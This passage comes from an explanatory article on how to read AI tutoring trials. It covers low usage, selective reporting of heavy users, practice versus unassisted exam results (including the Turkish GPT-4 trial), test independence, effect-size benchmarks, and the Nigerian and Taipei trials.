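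One district ran the sessions in after-school clubs with club staff as helpers, and the other ran them during the school day with older pupils as helpers. Among the children assigned to work alone, 39% in the first district and 47% in the second never used the platform. Counting those who never used it, children in this group averaged 2.2 minutes a week in the first district and 5.2 in the second.

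Children who used the system spent a reasonable amount of time on it in the weeks they logged on, averaging 13 and 26 minutes, but in most weeks they didn't use it at all. They were also more likely than non-users to be good readers already and less likely to receive special education.

The helpers spent about half of each session on conversation, which left roughly 15 minutes for the platform. Weekly use still rose by 1.0 minute in the after-school clubs (p < 0.10) and 4.4 minutes in the schools. Children read 71% and 80% more stories, respectively, from a very low base. Helpers had no detectable effect on whether a child ever logged on.

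Reading scores did not improve in either district. The estimated effects were slightly negative (−0.05 and −0.13 SD), and neither was significant. Over the whole trial, the helpers added about 22 minutes of use per child in one district and 98 in the other. If reading practice raised scores at the same rate as maths practice did in Tennessee, 98 extra minutes would raise them by about 0.01 SD, which is too small to detect with that district's margin of error of about ±0.28 SD.

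Carly Robinson told Chalkbeat, in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, that the result does not mean AI tutoring fails: "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out." She is right, but higher dosage alone would not have shown whether the AI platform teaches reading. Both groups had the platform, so the trials could test only what a human helper adds to it. Testing the platform itself would require a comparison group without it.

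It is also unclear who decided not to use the system. The children were mostly between six and eleven, and adults may have given them something else to do, possibly something better. In the second district, children working alone averaged 18 minutes a week at one school and 3 at the other. Both schools had the same software and the same age group, so the sixfold difference probably has a lot to do with how the adults ran the sessions.

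### The 5 percent problem

Companies often get around the problem of low use by reporting results only for students who used a product as recommended. Laurence Holt named this practice in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*. In 2022, Khan Academy's researchers reported an effect of 0.26 SD across 99 school districts for such students, who made up 4.7% of those in the study. Holt lists similar claims for the maths programmes DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, and says they are based on a similarly low share of students.

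Even if Khan Academy caused the entire 0.26 SD, and nobody else gained anything, the average gain across all students would be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.012 SD. Khan Academy probably did not cause all of the 0.26 SD, because students who stick to a recommended half-hour a week tend to be motivated or have motivated teachers. Holt suspects that these students might have done as well with pencil and paper. He adds that federal evidence rules set a minimum number of students for a study but do not address what share of all users those students represent.

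Yamkovenko's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* describes a study of 200,000 Khan Academy users. The researchers replaced each student's own practice time with the average for their classmates, and compared the same students and teachers across years. This keeps an unusually keen student from distorting the result, but a teacher who improves in other ways during the same year could still do so.

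Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) reports that average use was only about six hours a year, yet test scores rose roughly in line with practice, with no minimum dose before gains appeared. The other 95% may therefore benefit too, but only slightly, since six hours at 0.0047 SD per hour comes to about 0.03 SD. The study was not a randomised trial. Two of its authors work for Khan Academy, and a third, Emma Brunskill, sits on the organisation's research advisory board.

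Schools can also increase how much students use the software. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a trial in India in which staff protected practice time, supervised it and coordinated the content with teachers. Khan Academy use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half an SD over 31 weeks. Students practised for about 21 extra hours, so the gain was more than 0.02 SD per extra hour, roughly three times the Tennessee rate. The extra practice alone probably does not explain a gain that large. Supervision and better coordination may have helped students directly, in which case the gain per hour overstates the effect of an hour on the software.

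## What is measured, and how long afterwards

With an AI tutor, a student can finish more problems and get more of them right without knowing any more maths afterwards. Researchers can measure performance while the AI is available (an assisted outcome) or when nobody can use it (an unassisted outcome), and the two can move in opposite directions.

Suppose the invented school sets 20 homework problems. A student working alone works through all of them and gets 10 right. With a chatbot, the same student copies 12 answers, 10 of them correct, and works through the other 8 problems, getting 4 right. The homework score rises from 50% to 70%. Suppose also that a student who skipped the homework would score 50 on the June test, and that each problem a student works through adds half a point, whether or not the answer is right. The student scores 60 after working alone but 54 after using the chatbot.

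Students who use the chatbot could still score higher if it also explained things well, but each of the 8 remaining problems would have to add 1.25 points instead of 0.5 just to make up for the 12 they copied. So whether AI help raises or lowers the test score depends on how much work students hand over and how much more they learn from the rest.

Which outcome matters, performance with AI or without it, depends on the purpose. An employer may care only about how well employees work with AI, at least until they need a skill they have lost, such as programming. A school teaches fractions partly because students need them for algebra, so it usually needs to know how well students do without AI.

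### The Turkish high-school trial

The best-known trial to measure both is the one that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025. It took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. A teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on problems, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Only the practice period differed between the three groups:

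- The control group had textbooks and notes but no laptops.
- The "GPT Base" group had a chat page much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had the same page and model, but teachers had added the correct solution and common mistakes to the prompt, which also told GPT-4 to give hints and never the full solution.

The researchers assigned whole classes to conditions. The school fills its ordinary classes at random but not its honours classes, which the main analysis leaves out. Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to try hard on both. Outside graders marked the papers.

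The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives these results, with scores converted here to a scale of 0 to 100:

| | Practice, with AI available | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's average | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Effect of GPT Base | +13.7 (±6) | −5.4 (±4) |
| Effect of GPT Tutor | +36.1 (±6) | −0.4 (±3) |

The abstract gives the effects as percentages of the control average, with gains of 48% and 127% in practice and a loss of 17% on the exam for GPT Base. The 17% sounds larger than it is because the control average was so low. The loss is about 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.04 to 0.35.

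GPT Tutor made no detectable difference to exam scores, and the margin of error allows for a benefit of at most about 0.08 SD. A company that measured only practice scores would have concluded that the tutor was very successful.

Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

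#### Why the exam scores fell

When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Students with GPT Base did worse on the practice problems where it more often made errors of logic, but not detectably worse on the matching exam problems. The researchers conclude that students mostly copied answers without taking in the reasoning, right or wrong. The chat logs fit this account, since the most common message in the GPT Base group was a request for the answer.

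The laptops probably did not cause the loss, because the GPT Tutor group had them too. GPT Tutor's prompt gave the model the correct solutions and instructed it not to reveal them to students. No group got only one of these safeguards, so it is less clear which of them prevented the harm.

The exam came at the end of the same session as the practice. The trial is therefore good evidence that students learned less from a practice period when they could ask for answers, but not that they knew less maths at the end of the year.

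### Do the results still hold with newer models?

The trial's model was right only half the time, so it poorly represents the models that students use in 2026, which rarely get school maths wrong. In a regression that accounts for GPT-4's error rate on each problem, GPT Base raises practice scores by 36 points on problems that GPT-4 always solved, about as much as GPT Tutor does. The estimated effect on exam scores for those problems is −3.5 points, give or take about 5. This suggests that a more accurate model would probably have widened the gap between practice and exam scores, because copying its answers would have raised practice scores more.

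Later trials have nevertheless found gains on unassisted tests. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students in Berlin studied an economics text for 25 minutes and then took a test without the text or AI. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with the text alone. The gain was 0.34 SD for students who had the tutor throughout and a non-significant 0.13 SD for those who had to read for 10 minutes first, although the researchers had expected the initial reading to help.

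The Berlin tutor also ran on GPT-4, so the difference from the Turkish result can't be due to a better model. The task is a more likely reason. Students in Berlin had no problems to hand in, so they had no use for copied answers and could benefit from the tutor only by understanding the text.

In the supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes, undergraduates had to write an essay, a task that those with AI access could delegate. Graders rated the essays of students with access 0.34 SD higher, but this is an assisted outcome, and a detector flagged more of their text as AI-written. A week later, all the students wrote another essay on the topic without AI. The group that had had access still scored 0.24 SD higher and was also still ahead on a knowledge test.

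The students who had AI write for them are the exception. Their first essays were better than the comparison group's, but the advantage was gone a week later. Just 9% of AI users used it only this way, while 61% used it mainly to explain things and most of the rest did both. Students chose how to use the AI, so the differences in results may partly reflect which students chose each use. The pattern is still what we would expect from the homework example.

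Later results are mixed. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports a semester-long trial with about 450 undergraduates in which an AI tutor had no significant effect on achievement, interest, engagement or confidence. The Turkish result is best read as a finding about students who can get answers to set problems on request.

### Better practice, same test scores

The NUMI experiment in Tennessee had a tutor that made copying difficult, and its researchers also measured practice and learning separately. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes one class period of maths practice at 20 schools in March 2026, followed about a week later by a short test. At login, the platform drew lots for each student three times:

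- AI help, or the same platform without AI, which displayed a worked solution after each mistake
- a "mastery" rule, under which students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, or freedom to move on sooner
- one of two maths topics for the student's grade

The three draws produce eight groups, in a 2 × 2 × 2 factorial design. Every student counts towards all three comparisons, and the researchers could also see whether AI help and the mastery rule worked better together. Students practised one topic, chosen by draw, but were tested on both. This provides a further check, because an effect of better teaching should appear mainly on the practised topic. Of the 6,997 students who logged in, 6,327 took the test.

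The AI tutor gave a first hint on request and started a guided walkthrough after mistakes. Under the mastery rule, students with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely than those without it to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt but almost three more minutes to get back to a correct answer. They also completed about three fewer questions in the first exercise.

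A week later, the students with AI under the mastery rule got the practised question from that exercise right 40.2% of the time, compared with 37.0% without AI. The difference, calculated from unrounded figures, is 3.1 points (p = 0.065), with a confidence interval from just below zero to about 6 points. The two groups scored almost the same on the matching question from the topic they had not practised.

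The researchers sensibly focus on this result because nearly every student reached the first exercise, whereas AI and the mastery rule both changed who reached the second. They had also pre-registered the prediction that AI and the mastery rule would work better together. But the students without the mastery rule did slightly worse with AI. Averaged across the groups with and without the mastery rule, AI's effect on the two practised questions is almost exactly zero, with a margin of about ±2 percentage points per question. One class period was unlikely to change much, and two questions on the practised topic measure each student very roughly.

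The mastery rule shows how platform data can mislead. Among students without AI, the rule raised the share who got three questions in a row right from 30% to 58%. A company could truthfully advertise that nearly twice as many students "mastered" the exercise, but the rule made no detectable difference on the test a week later. Some students may have forgotten what they learned, and others may have kept trying similar questions until they got three in a row right by luck.

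### What makes a test fair

The What Works Clearinghouse sets four requirements for an outcome measure. The first is face validity, which means that the measure must test what it claims to test. A reading comprehension test that only timed how fast children read aloud would fail.

The second is reliability, or consistent results. Reviewers require an internal consistency of at least 0.60, a correlation of at least 0.40 between repeated tests, or a correlation of at least 0.50 between two people scoring the same work. An unreliable test doesn't bias a difference in points, but it does shrink the effect size, because random errors spread the scores out. If $r$ is the reliability, then

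$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r}$$

At the minimum of 0.60, a true effect of 0.20 SD appears as 0.15.

The third requirement is that researchers collect the data in the same way from both groups. If the AI group takes the test inside the tutoring app and the comparison group takes it on paper, familiarity with the app could produce a difference in scores. Testing the groups on different dates or with different examiners could do the same.

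The fourth is that the test must not be overaligned with the product. Suppose an AI reading tutor drills 50 rare words and the final test uses those words in its passages. The comparison group never saw them, so the test favours the AI group even if its members read no better. The rule exempts material that people have to learn directly, so a test of reciting the alphabet is fair even if only one group practised it.

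The Turkish exam closely resembled the practice problems, but it was not overaligned, because all three groups had practised on the same ones. It was still narrow, because students could have done well on it without being able to solve less familiar problems.

#### Tests that researchers write themselves

A test can pass all four checks and still overstate a product's effect, so reviewers also ask whether the test is independent. They never count a test as independent if the product's developer made it to go with the product, and they count one that the researchers wrote only if it has since come into wider use.

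In 2023, Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin examined how much it matters who made the test, using studies that the Clearinghouse had reviewed. Their sample had 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes, according to the research digest EdCentral. Effects were larger on average when the researchers or developers had made the test. Differences in study quality, implementation, participants or type of programme did not appear to explain the gap.

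Earlier work reviewed by Gilbert and Soland (2026) in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* found that effects are often twice as large on researcher-made tests as on independent ones. Their own analysis of 54 outcomes from 32 trials found a gap of 0.14 SD, which is larger than many of the effects in AI trials. The gap can be much bigger for a single programme. Halpin, in *Statistical Methods and Sensitivity Analyses*, gives the example of one with an effect of 0.30 SD on the researchers' test and 0.05 SD on an independent test.

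Part of the reason is the choice of test questions. A programme might raise success rates by 20 percentage points on questions close to what it taught and by 2 points on other questions in the subject. A ten-question test would then show an average effect of 16.4 points if eight of its questions were close to what was taught, but 3.8 points if only one was. This can happen without cheating, because people who know a programme well naturally write questions about what it covers.

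Gilbert and Soland tested this explanation by looking at how much effects varied between questions on the same test. This variation accounted for only about 0.02 of the 0.14 SD gap in their sample, leaving most of it unexplained. In Halpin's example, effects on particular questions account for 68% of the discrepancy.

Independent tests, by contrast, can miss a real gain, as when an AI tutor spends a month on fractions and the state test has three questions about them. The best solution is to use both kinds of test and report the results separately. A large effect on the researchers' test and none on the independent one suggests that students learned the specific material but little that carried over.

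### Grades, surveys and supervised exams

Course grades often include work done with AI, so they can't be assumed to measure unassisted performance. In the homework example, if homework counts for 40% of the grade and the test for 60%, the student would get 56 points working alone and 60.4 with the chatbot, despite having learned less with it. Clearinghouse reviewers presume that grade point averages are reliable as long as every school in the study calculates them on the same scale. A common scale is no longer enough, because a consistent grade can still measure the student and the chatbot together.

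Self-reports can't replace tests of learning, because students can misjudge how much they learned, as the Turkish students did, and may also hide how they use AI. Large surveys have found little change in how many high-school students admit to cheating since ChatGPT appeared. Surveys designed to make admissions less embarrassing put the share of college students who have used AI to cheat at 20% to 34%. Self-reports are sometimes accurate. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, students with AI access estimated its effect on their scores quite accurately, while those without it overestimated the effect. But researchers can't tell whether such estimates are accurate without a test. Loneliness is an exception, because researchers want to measure the person's own experience.

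The strongest case for supervising exams comes from ALEKS, a maths platform that McGraw Hill sells to schools and colleges. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving objects on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems, while there was no detectable change among ten-year-olds.

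The researchers then looked at college placement tests. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. For a student who used to have a 60% chance of getting a word problem right, that means a chance of about 53% on a supervised test and about 74% on an unsupervised one. The unsupervised results alone would have suggested that students were getting much better at word problems.

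Rismanchian and colleagues, four of whom work for McGraw Hill, attribute the supervised decline to students' use of AI while studying. This is plausible but less certain than they suggest. Supervised scores on word problems would also fall if students had become worse at reading long questions, and AI help during the test would still raise unsupervised scores. The supervised estimate is also based on fewer than 7,000 answers, and its confidence interval ranges from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. The case for supervising tests doesn't depend on what caused the supervised decline, because the rise in unsupervised scores is hard to explain without AI.

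This is why the 19-university trial counted only supervised exams, though this meant losing classes. Supervision also has to be strict. In Berlin, Fischer and colleagues blocked other websites and had staff check that every tutor window was closed before announcing a code that unlocked the test. Two participants still kept a window open, and the researchers excluded them.

### How long an effect lasts

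Most of these tests took place within a week of the last use of AI. Effects can change after that, or while people are still using the system.

A novelty effect is a change in behaviour caused by a product being new. Students may try harder in the first weeks with a chatbot and then lose interest. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which students' interest in language exercises with a chatbot dropped sharply after the first exposure. In Turkey, by contrast, students with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem as the sessions went on, and more of them asked for help or tried an answer instead of requesting the solution. A short trial could therefore overstate or understate what a school would see after a year.

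In education trials, effects often shrink after the programme ends, which is called fade-out. People forget what they learned, but the comparison group can also catch up. If the invented school's tutor teaches fractions in March and the comparison group learns them in ordinary lessons in May, the gap closes by June even if nobody forgets anything. Harm can disappear in the same way if students who copied their homework catch up when they revise for the exam, but it can also grow if the next topic requires the one they missed.

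Fade-out is hard to measure. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the gain on the knowledge test fell from 7.2 percentage points on the day to 3.9 a week later, a drop of almost half. Measured in standard deviations, the gain fell by only a quarter, from 0.28 to 0.21, because scores on the second test were less spread out. With 211 students, either drop could easily be due to chance.

Even with a longer gap before testing, a study can't establish whether the benefits of using AI last if the comparison group used it too. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a session in which AI quizzed them before a lesson. Students who then had scheduled practice at recalling the material did better than those who studied with AI as they liked, but both groups had the initial AI session, so the study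 can't establish whether its benefits lasted. Likewise, in a five-month Python course that The Hechinger Report describes, students did better on the final exam when an AI tutor chose problems to suit them, but the comparison group also had the tutor, with problems in a fixed order.

The trials that did compare AI with no AI have followed people for these periods:

| Trial | Time with the AI | Last unassisted test so far |
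|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Up to 25 minutes | Straight afterwards |
| Bastani and colleagues | Practice periods in four classes | At the end of each class |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | About a week later |
| *Making AI Tutoring Productive* | One class period | About a week later |
| *AI Tutors in Higher Education* | One semester | After the semester's treatment |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Up to two school years | End of each term, while the programme ran |

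The Khanmigo trial in the last row is by far the longest, but a test at the end of two years of tutoring mostly measures the effect of continued access. To find out whether the benefit lasts, researchers have to test the same people again after access ends.

A claim of lasting benefit or harm requires the two randomly assigned groups to still be intact at the later test. Many trials give the comparison group the AI system as soon as the first results are in, which is fair to the participants but ends the comparison. Researchers also need to track down people who have changed schools and record how much AI both groups used in the meantime. The later test must be supervised, and it needs a larger sample than the first because a faded effect is harder to detect.

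Oreopoulos and Low could follow both groups after the remedial sessions end, because the district already tests its students every term. This would work as long as the comparison grades don't also switch to Khan Academy with Khanmigo.

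## How large an effect is

Effect sizes in standard deviations (SD) let readers compare trials that used different tests. But the SD depends on the test and on who took it, so identical learning produces different effect sizes when either changes.

### One gain, five effect sizes

Suppose the invented school's tutor taught only fractions, and students who were offered it became 10 percentage points more likely to get a fractions question right. Ten of the 100 questions on the June test are about fractions, so the average score rises by one point. The school could report this gain in several ways:

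| Scores used | Average gain | SD | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| June test, whole year group | 1 point | 10 points | 0.10 |
| June test, lowest-scoring third | 1 point | 5.3 points | 0.19 |
| June test, national sample | 1 point | 14 points | 0.07 |
| Test of 20 fractions questions, whole year group | 2 answers | 5 answers | 0.40 |
| Test of 5 fractions questions, whole year group | 0.5 answers | 1.5 answers | 0.33 |

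Students in the lowest third have similar scores, so one point is a larger share of the spread between them. (The 5.3 assumes that scores follow a normal curve.) Scores vary more across the country than within one school, so the same point looks smaller when it is compared with the national spread. The effect looks larger on a test that covers only fractions, because every question is about something the tutor taught. Cutting that test to five questions makes it less reliable, which shrinks the measured effect.

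A remedial programme can appear more effective than a programme for everyone even if both teach equally well. Researchers can prevent this confusion by reporting the raw gain and which group's standard deviation they divided it by.

### Cohen's labels and Kraft's benchmarks

Many researchers call an effect of 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, using cut-offs that the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed more than 50 years ago. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, the cut-offs came from social psychology experiments, mostly with American university students. An experimenter in a laboratory can measure a narrow reaction minutes after causing it, while a school programme is only one of many things that affect a year's test results.

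Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, proposed new benchmarks for causal studies that use standardised achievement tests. Kraft examined nearly 750 randomised trials of education programmes and found a median effect of 0.10 SD. Dividing the effects into thirds gave these cut-offs:

- below 0.05 SD is small
- from 0.05 to just under 0.20 SD is medium
- 0.20 SD and above is large

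The median programme's effect would count as less than small by Cohen's labels. According to Kraft, these labels lead researchers to plan trials too small to detect realistic effects, journalists to misjudge results, and policymakers to reject programmes that do better than the available alternatives.

Kraft also classifies programmes by both effect and cost, with three levels of each. By this measure, 0.10 SD from software at $20 a student is a much better result than 0.10 SD from human tutoring at $2,000. A second grid pairs effect with how easily a programme can expand. The Albert Shanker Institute's *Interpreting Effect Sizes In Education Research* calls the framework "an excellent starting point".

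Hill, Bloom and colleagues argued in *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (2008) that no universal cut-off can work for judging effect sizes. They proposed comparing an effect with how much students normally learn in a year, with the gaps between groups that policymakers want to close, and with the results of similar programmes. For example, an effect of 0.10 SD might close half of one achievement gap but a tenth of another.

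Dividing past results into thirds also shows only how a programme ranks. If most programmes fail, one that barely helps can rank in the middle third. In *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, Kraft (2023) emphasises how often programmes fail, noting that 36% of effects from randomised trials are below 0.05 SD and that there are probably many more in unpublished trials. Kraft thinks schools can aim high without dismissing smaller improvements.

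The bigger problem for AI trials is that many don't use standardised tests. The effect in the Harvard physics trial was 0.73 to 1.3 SD, several times Kraft's threshold for a large effect, but students took a test on one lesson straight after studying it. Calling that effect "large" on Kraft's scale would be the same mistake as comparing the fractions quiz with the June test.

### What large commissioned trials found

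Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, analysed 141 randomised trials with more than 1.2 million students in total. The Education Endowment Foundation commissioned 82 of them, and the US evaluation centre NCEE commissioned the rest. Both funders publish every result, so the average effect includes interventions that failed.

The average effect was 0.06 SD, or 0.04 when more precise trials get more weight. Khanmigo's effect of 0.06 SD is therefore ordinary for a school programme in a rigorous trial, although it is below Kraft's median.

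The estimates were also imprecise. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of an estimate. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The average interval in these trials was 0.30 SD wide. With an interval of that width, an estimate of 0.06 SD is compatible with effects from −0.09 SD, which is a harm, to +0.21 SD, which is a large benefit on Kraft's scale.

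Power is the chance that a trial produces a statistically significant result when the true effect is a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For an effect of 0.06 SD, average power in the 141 trials was 23%, and nine trials reached 80%.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which compares how well two hypotheses predict its data. Here the hypotheses were that the programme worked and that it did nothing. In 40% of the trials, neither hypothesis predicted the data three times as well as the other, so the result was inconclusive. The data favoured no effect in 38% of the trials and a benefit in 23%.

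The programmes had all looked promising to their funders. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis suggest that the research behind them may have been unreliable, that developers may have turned good research into poor programmes, or that the programmes may have worked but the trials measured outcomes too far removed from what the programmes taught. One trial, for example, paid pupils to be more motivated but measured their national exam results rather than their motivation.

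Larger trials can detect smaller effects, but detecting an effect of 0.04 SD with 80% power takes nearly 20,000 students, even when researchers can assign each one separately. Sims responded that much larger trials were feasible and affordable. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2020), in *On the practicality of extremely large educational RCTs*, doubt that they are. AI companies may find large trials easier to run than most, because their software can randomise students at login, as in the NUMI experiment. Researchers still need schools to set aside time for a test.

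### Why significant results from small trials exaggerate

In a small trial, an estimate has to be large to be statistically significant. If the true effect is small, all the significant estimates of a benefit may be too high. Let $\delta$ be the true effect and $s$ the standard error, with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ as in the attrition formula. The average significant estimate of a benefit is

$$E[\hat\delta \mid \hat\delta > 1.96s] = \delta + s\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}, \qquad c = 1.96 - \frac{\delta}{s}$$

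Here is what happens when the true effect is 0.10 SD and researchers assign students individually to two equal groups, without adjusting for earlier scores:

| Students | Smallest significant estimate | Chance of a significant benefit | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.28 | 11% | 0.34 |
| 800 | 0.14 | 29% | 0.18 |
| 3,200 | 0.07 | 81% | 0.11 |

In a trial with 200 students, a statistically significant estimate is on average more than three times the true effect, even if the researchers do everything honestly. This is often called the winner's curse. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found the most extreme effects, both positive and negative, mainly in the smaller trials.

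The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, as a journal or company might. Averaging every trial, including the disappointing ones, avoids it. A large number of students in a headline can also hide the problem. The 2,379 students in the Maryland trial may have been worth only about 270 independent observations, which would put that trial near the top row of the table.

### Converting effects into months of learning

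Few parents know what 0.15 SD means, so researchers often convert effects into time. They divide the effect, $d$, by the amount that students normally gain in a year, $g$:

$$\text{years of learning} = \frac{d}{g}$$

An effect of 0.15 SD equals 0.6 of a year's progress, or about seven months, if students normally gain 0.25 SD a year, but only 0.15 of a year, or less than two months, if they gain 1.0 SD. Both rates are realistic. Children in their first years of school can gain around one SD a year, while Lortie-Forgues and Inglis cite a difference of 0.23 SD in reading between American fifth and sixth graders, who are about 11.

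This conversion makes programmes look more effective in places where students normally learn little. If a country's schools got better and an AI tutor's effect stayed the same, the tutor would appear to provide fewer months of learning. If students normally gained nothing in a year, any positive effect would convert to infinitely many years of learning.

The effect and the yearly growth rate it is divided by should also come from the same kind of test. The fractions tutor raised scores on a fractions quiz by 0.40 SD. Dividing that by a growth rate of 0.25 SD a year on a broad maths test gives 1.6 years of learning. On the June test, the same gain equals 0.4 of a year.

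Converting an effect to percentiles doesn't require knowing how much students usually learn in a year. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.15 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 56th.

### The after-school trial in Nigeria

One of the most widely repeated claims about AI tutoring depends on converting an effect into years of learning. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested an after-school English programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. A World Bank blog post about the pilot, also titled *From chalkboards to chatbots*, reported that students had gained nearly two years of learning in six weeks.

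The students were about 15. Twice a week in June and July 2024, they worked in pairs for 90 minutes in a computer lab, using Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A teacher supplied an opening prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor, then walked around to keep the pairs on task. About half of the eligible students expressed interest. The researchers randomly assigned 657 of them to the programme and 671 to a comparison group that got no extra lessons. Attendance averaged 72%, despite power cuts and internet failures.

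At the end, students took a multiple-choice test on paper, which experts had written from the Nigerian curriculum. Most questions were about English, but some covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. The researchers separately collected the results of the schools' own English exam.

| Outcome | Effect in SD | Rough 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Final test, all questions | 0.31 | ±0.13 |
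| English questions | 0.24 | ±0.13 |
| Digital skills questions | 0.14 | ±0.15 |
| AI questions | 0.31 | ±0.15 |
| Schools' own English exam | 0.21 | ±0.13 |

The effect on English, 0.24 SD, is a better estimate than the 0.31 SD for the whole test. English was the researchers' main outcome, while the whole test included questions about AI. Those questions gave the programme's students an unfair advantage, because teachers had introduced them to Copilot and its risks. The school exam covered much more than the twelve sessions and still showed an effect of 0.21 SD, which supports the lower estimate.

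#### Missing students and one influential school

Only 422 students from the programme and 337 from the comparison group took the final test. Overall attrition was 43%, and the two groups' rates differed by 14 percentage points. That is more than double the difference the What Works Clearinghouse allows at that level of overall attrition, even under its optimistic assumptions. The main estimates cover only the 654 students who also had an earlier exam score.

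The direction of any bias is unclear. As in the Medly trials, the estimate is too low if weaker students were more likely to skip the test. But among the students who took it, the programme group had scored about 0.1 SD higher on earlier exams. De Simone and colleagues adjusted for the more recent of these exams, but that adjustment cannot correct for differences in motivation.

To address attrition, they give more weight to students who resembled the missing ones, which lowers the English effect to 0.19 SD and the school exam effect to 0.13 SD, both still significant. They also report Lee bounds of 0.20 to 0.24 SD for English, a surprisingly narrow range. Because 64% of the programme group took the test and only 50% of the other group did, the method should discard about a fifth of the programme group's scores. By a rough calculation, this would move the estimate by around 0.3 SD in either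 direction, enough to put the lower bound below zero. The published bounds therefore probably don't account for all the missing students.

San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank and reproduced all its tables and figures from the researchers' code. This rules out copying errors but doesn't show whether the bounds are the right ones.

The result also depends heavily on one school, Idia College, which had about a third of the students. Without it, the effect on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and is no longer significant at the 5% level. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to the loss of power in a smaller sample, which explains a wider margin of error but not why the estimate halved. The effect at Idia must have been roughly 0.6 SD, and finding out why would help anyone planning to repeat the programme.

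#### Extra time and extra help

The comparison group had no after-school English, so the effect includes about 13 hours of additional study. De Simone and colleagues doubt that extra time with a teacher explains the gain, because human tutoring has little effect unless the groups are very small, and these sessions averaged 30 students. They credit the combination of chatbot, prompts and teacher, and recommend a future trial that includes a group tutored by teachers without technology. The additional practice in English could still have helped students even without a chatbot or a tutor.

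They also argue that their estimates are too low because some comparison students attended the sessions, others may have learned from classmates in the programme, and many students had trouble creating accounts in the first weeks. These are good reasons to expect an underestimate, but nobody knows whether they outweigh any bias from the missing students.

#### From 0.24 SD to two years

De Simone and colleagues equate the English effect with 1.5 years of ordinary Nigerian schooling and the whole-test effect with two years. Both figures imply that students normally gain about 0.16 SD a year. If students normally gained 0.5 SD a year on this test, the English effect would equal about half a year of schooling.

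A rate of 0.5 SD is quite possible. The test covered English topics that the comparison students were also studying in class that term, and students can improve quickly on material they have just studied. The best benchmark would have been the comparison group's improvement on the same test, but the students took it only once.

De Simone and colleagues also predict that a full school year of sessions with perfect attendance would raise scores by 2.2 SD. If a year of schooling raises scores by 0.16 SD, that gain equals about 14 years of schooling. The prediction assumes that gains keep growing at the same rate from 12 sessions to 72. They found no sign of diminishing returns, but a six-week trial could hardly have detected any that set in later.

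They also give a more modest conversion, into years of schooling in a top-performing country. By that measure, the English gain is worth 0.9 of a year if it lasts for the students' remaining three years at school, and 0.3 if it lasts for one. They advise readers to use such figures to rank programmes and not to take small differences literally. The pilot cost about $48 a student, so it could be good value even if the true effect were half the estimate.

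### The trial of personalised problems in Taipei

The Python course that The Hechinger Report described led to a similar claim. Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran the course at ten high schools in Taipei in the first half of 2025 (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). Students watched video lectures and practised on problems that GPT-4o had drafted and teaching assistants had checked. For a randomly chosen half of the students, an algorithm set the difficulty of each problem. Both groups had the AI tutor, so the trial tested only the choice of problems.

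The algorithm used the number of serious attempts at each problem and the student's chats with the tutor to estimate how well the student had mastered a topic. A language model classified attempts as serious or not and rated how productive the chats were. The algorithm then simulated many possible sequences of problems and used the results to pick the next difficulty level.

On a paper final exam taken without devices, students who received personalised problems averaged 3.6 points more than the comparison group, which averaged about 32. The standard deviation (SD) was about 23 points. After adjustment for students' backgrounds, the effect was 0.15 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.28.

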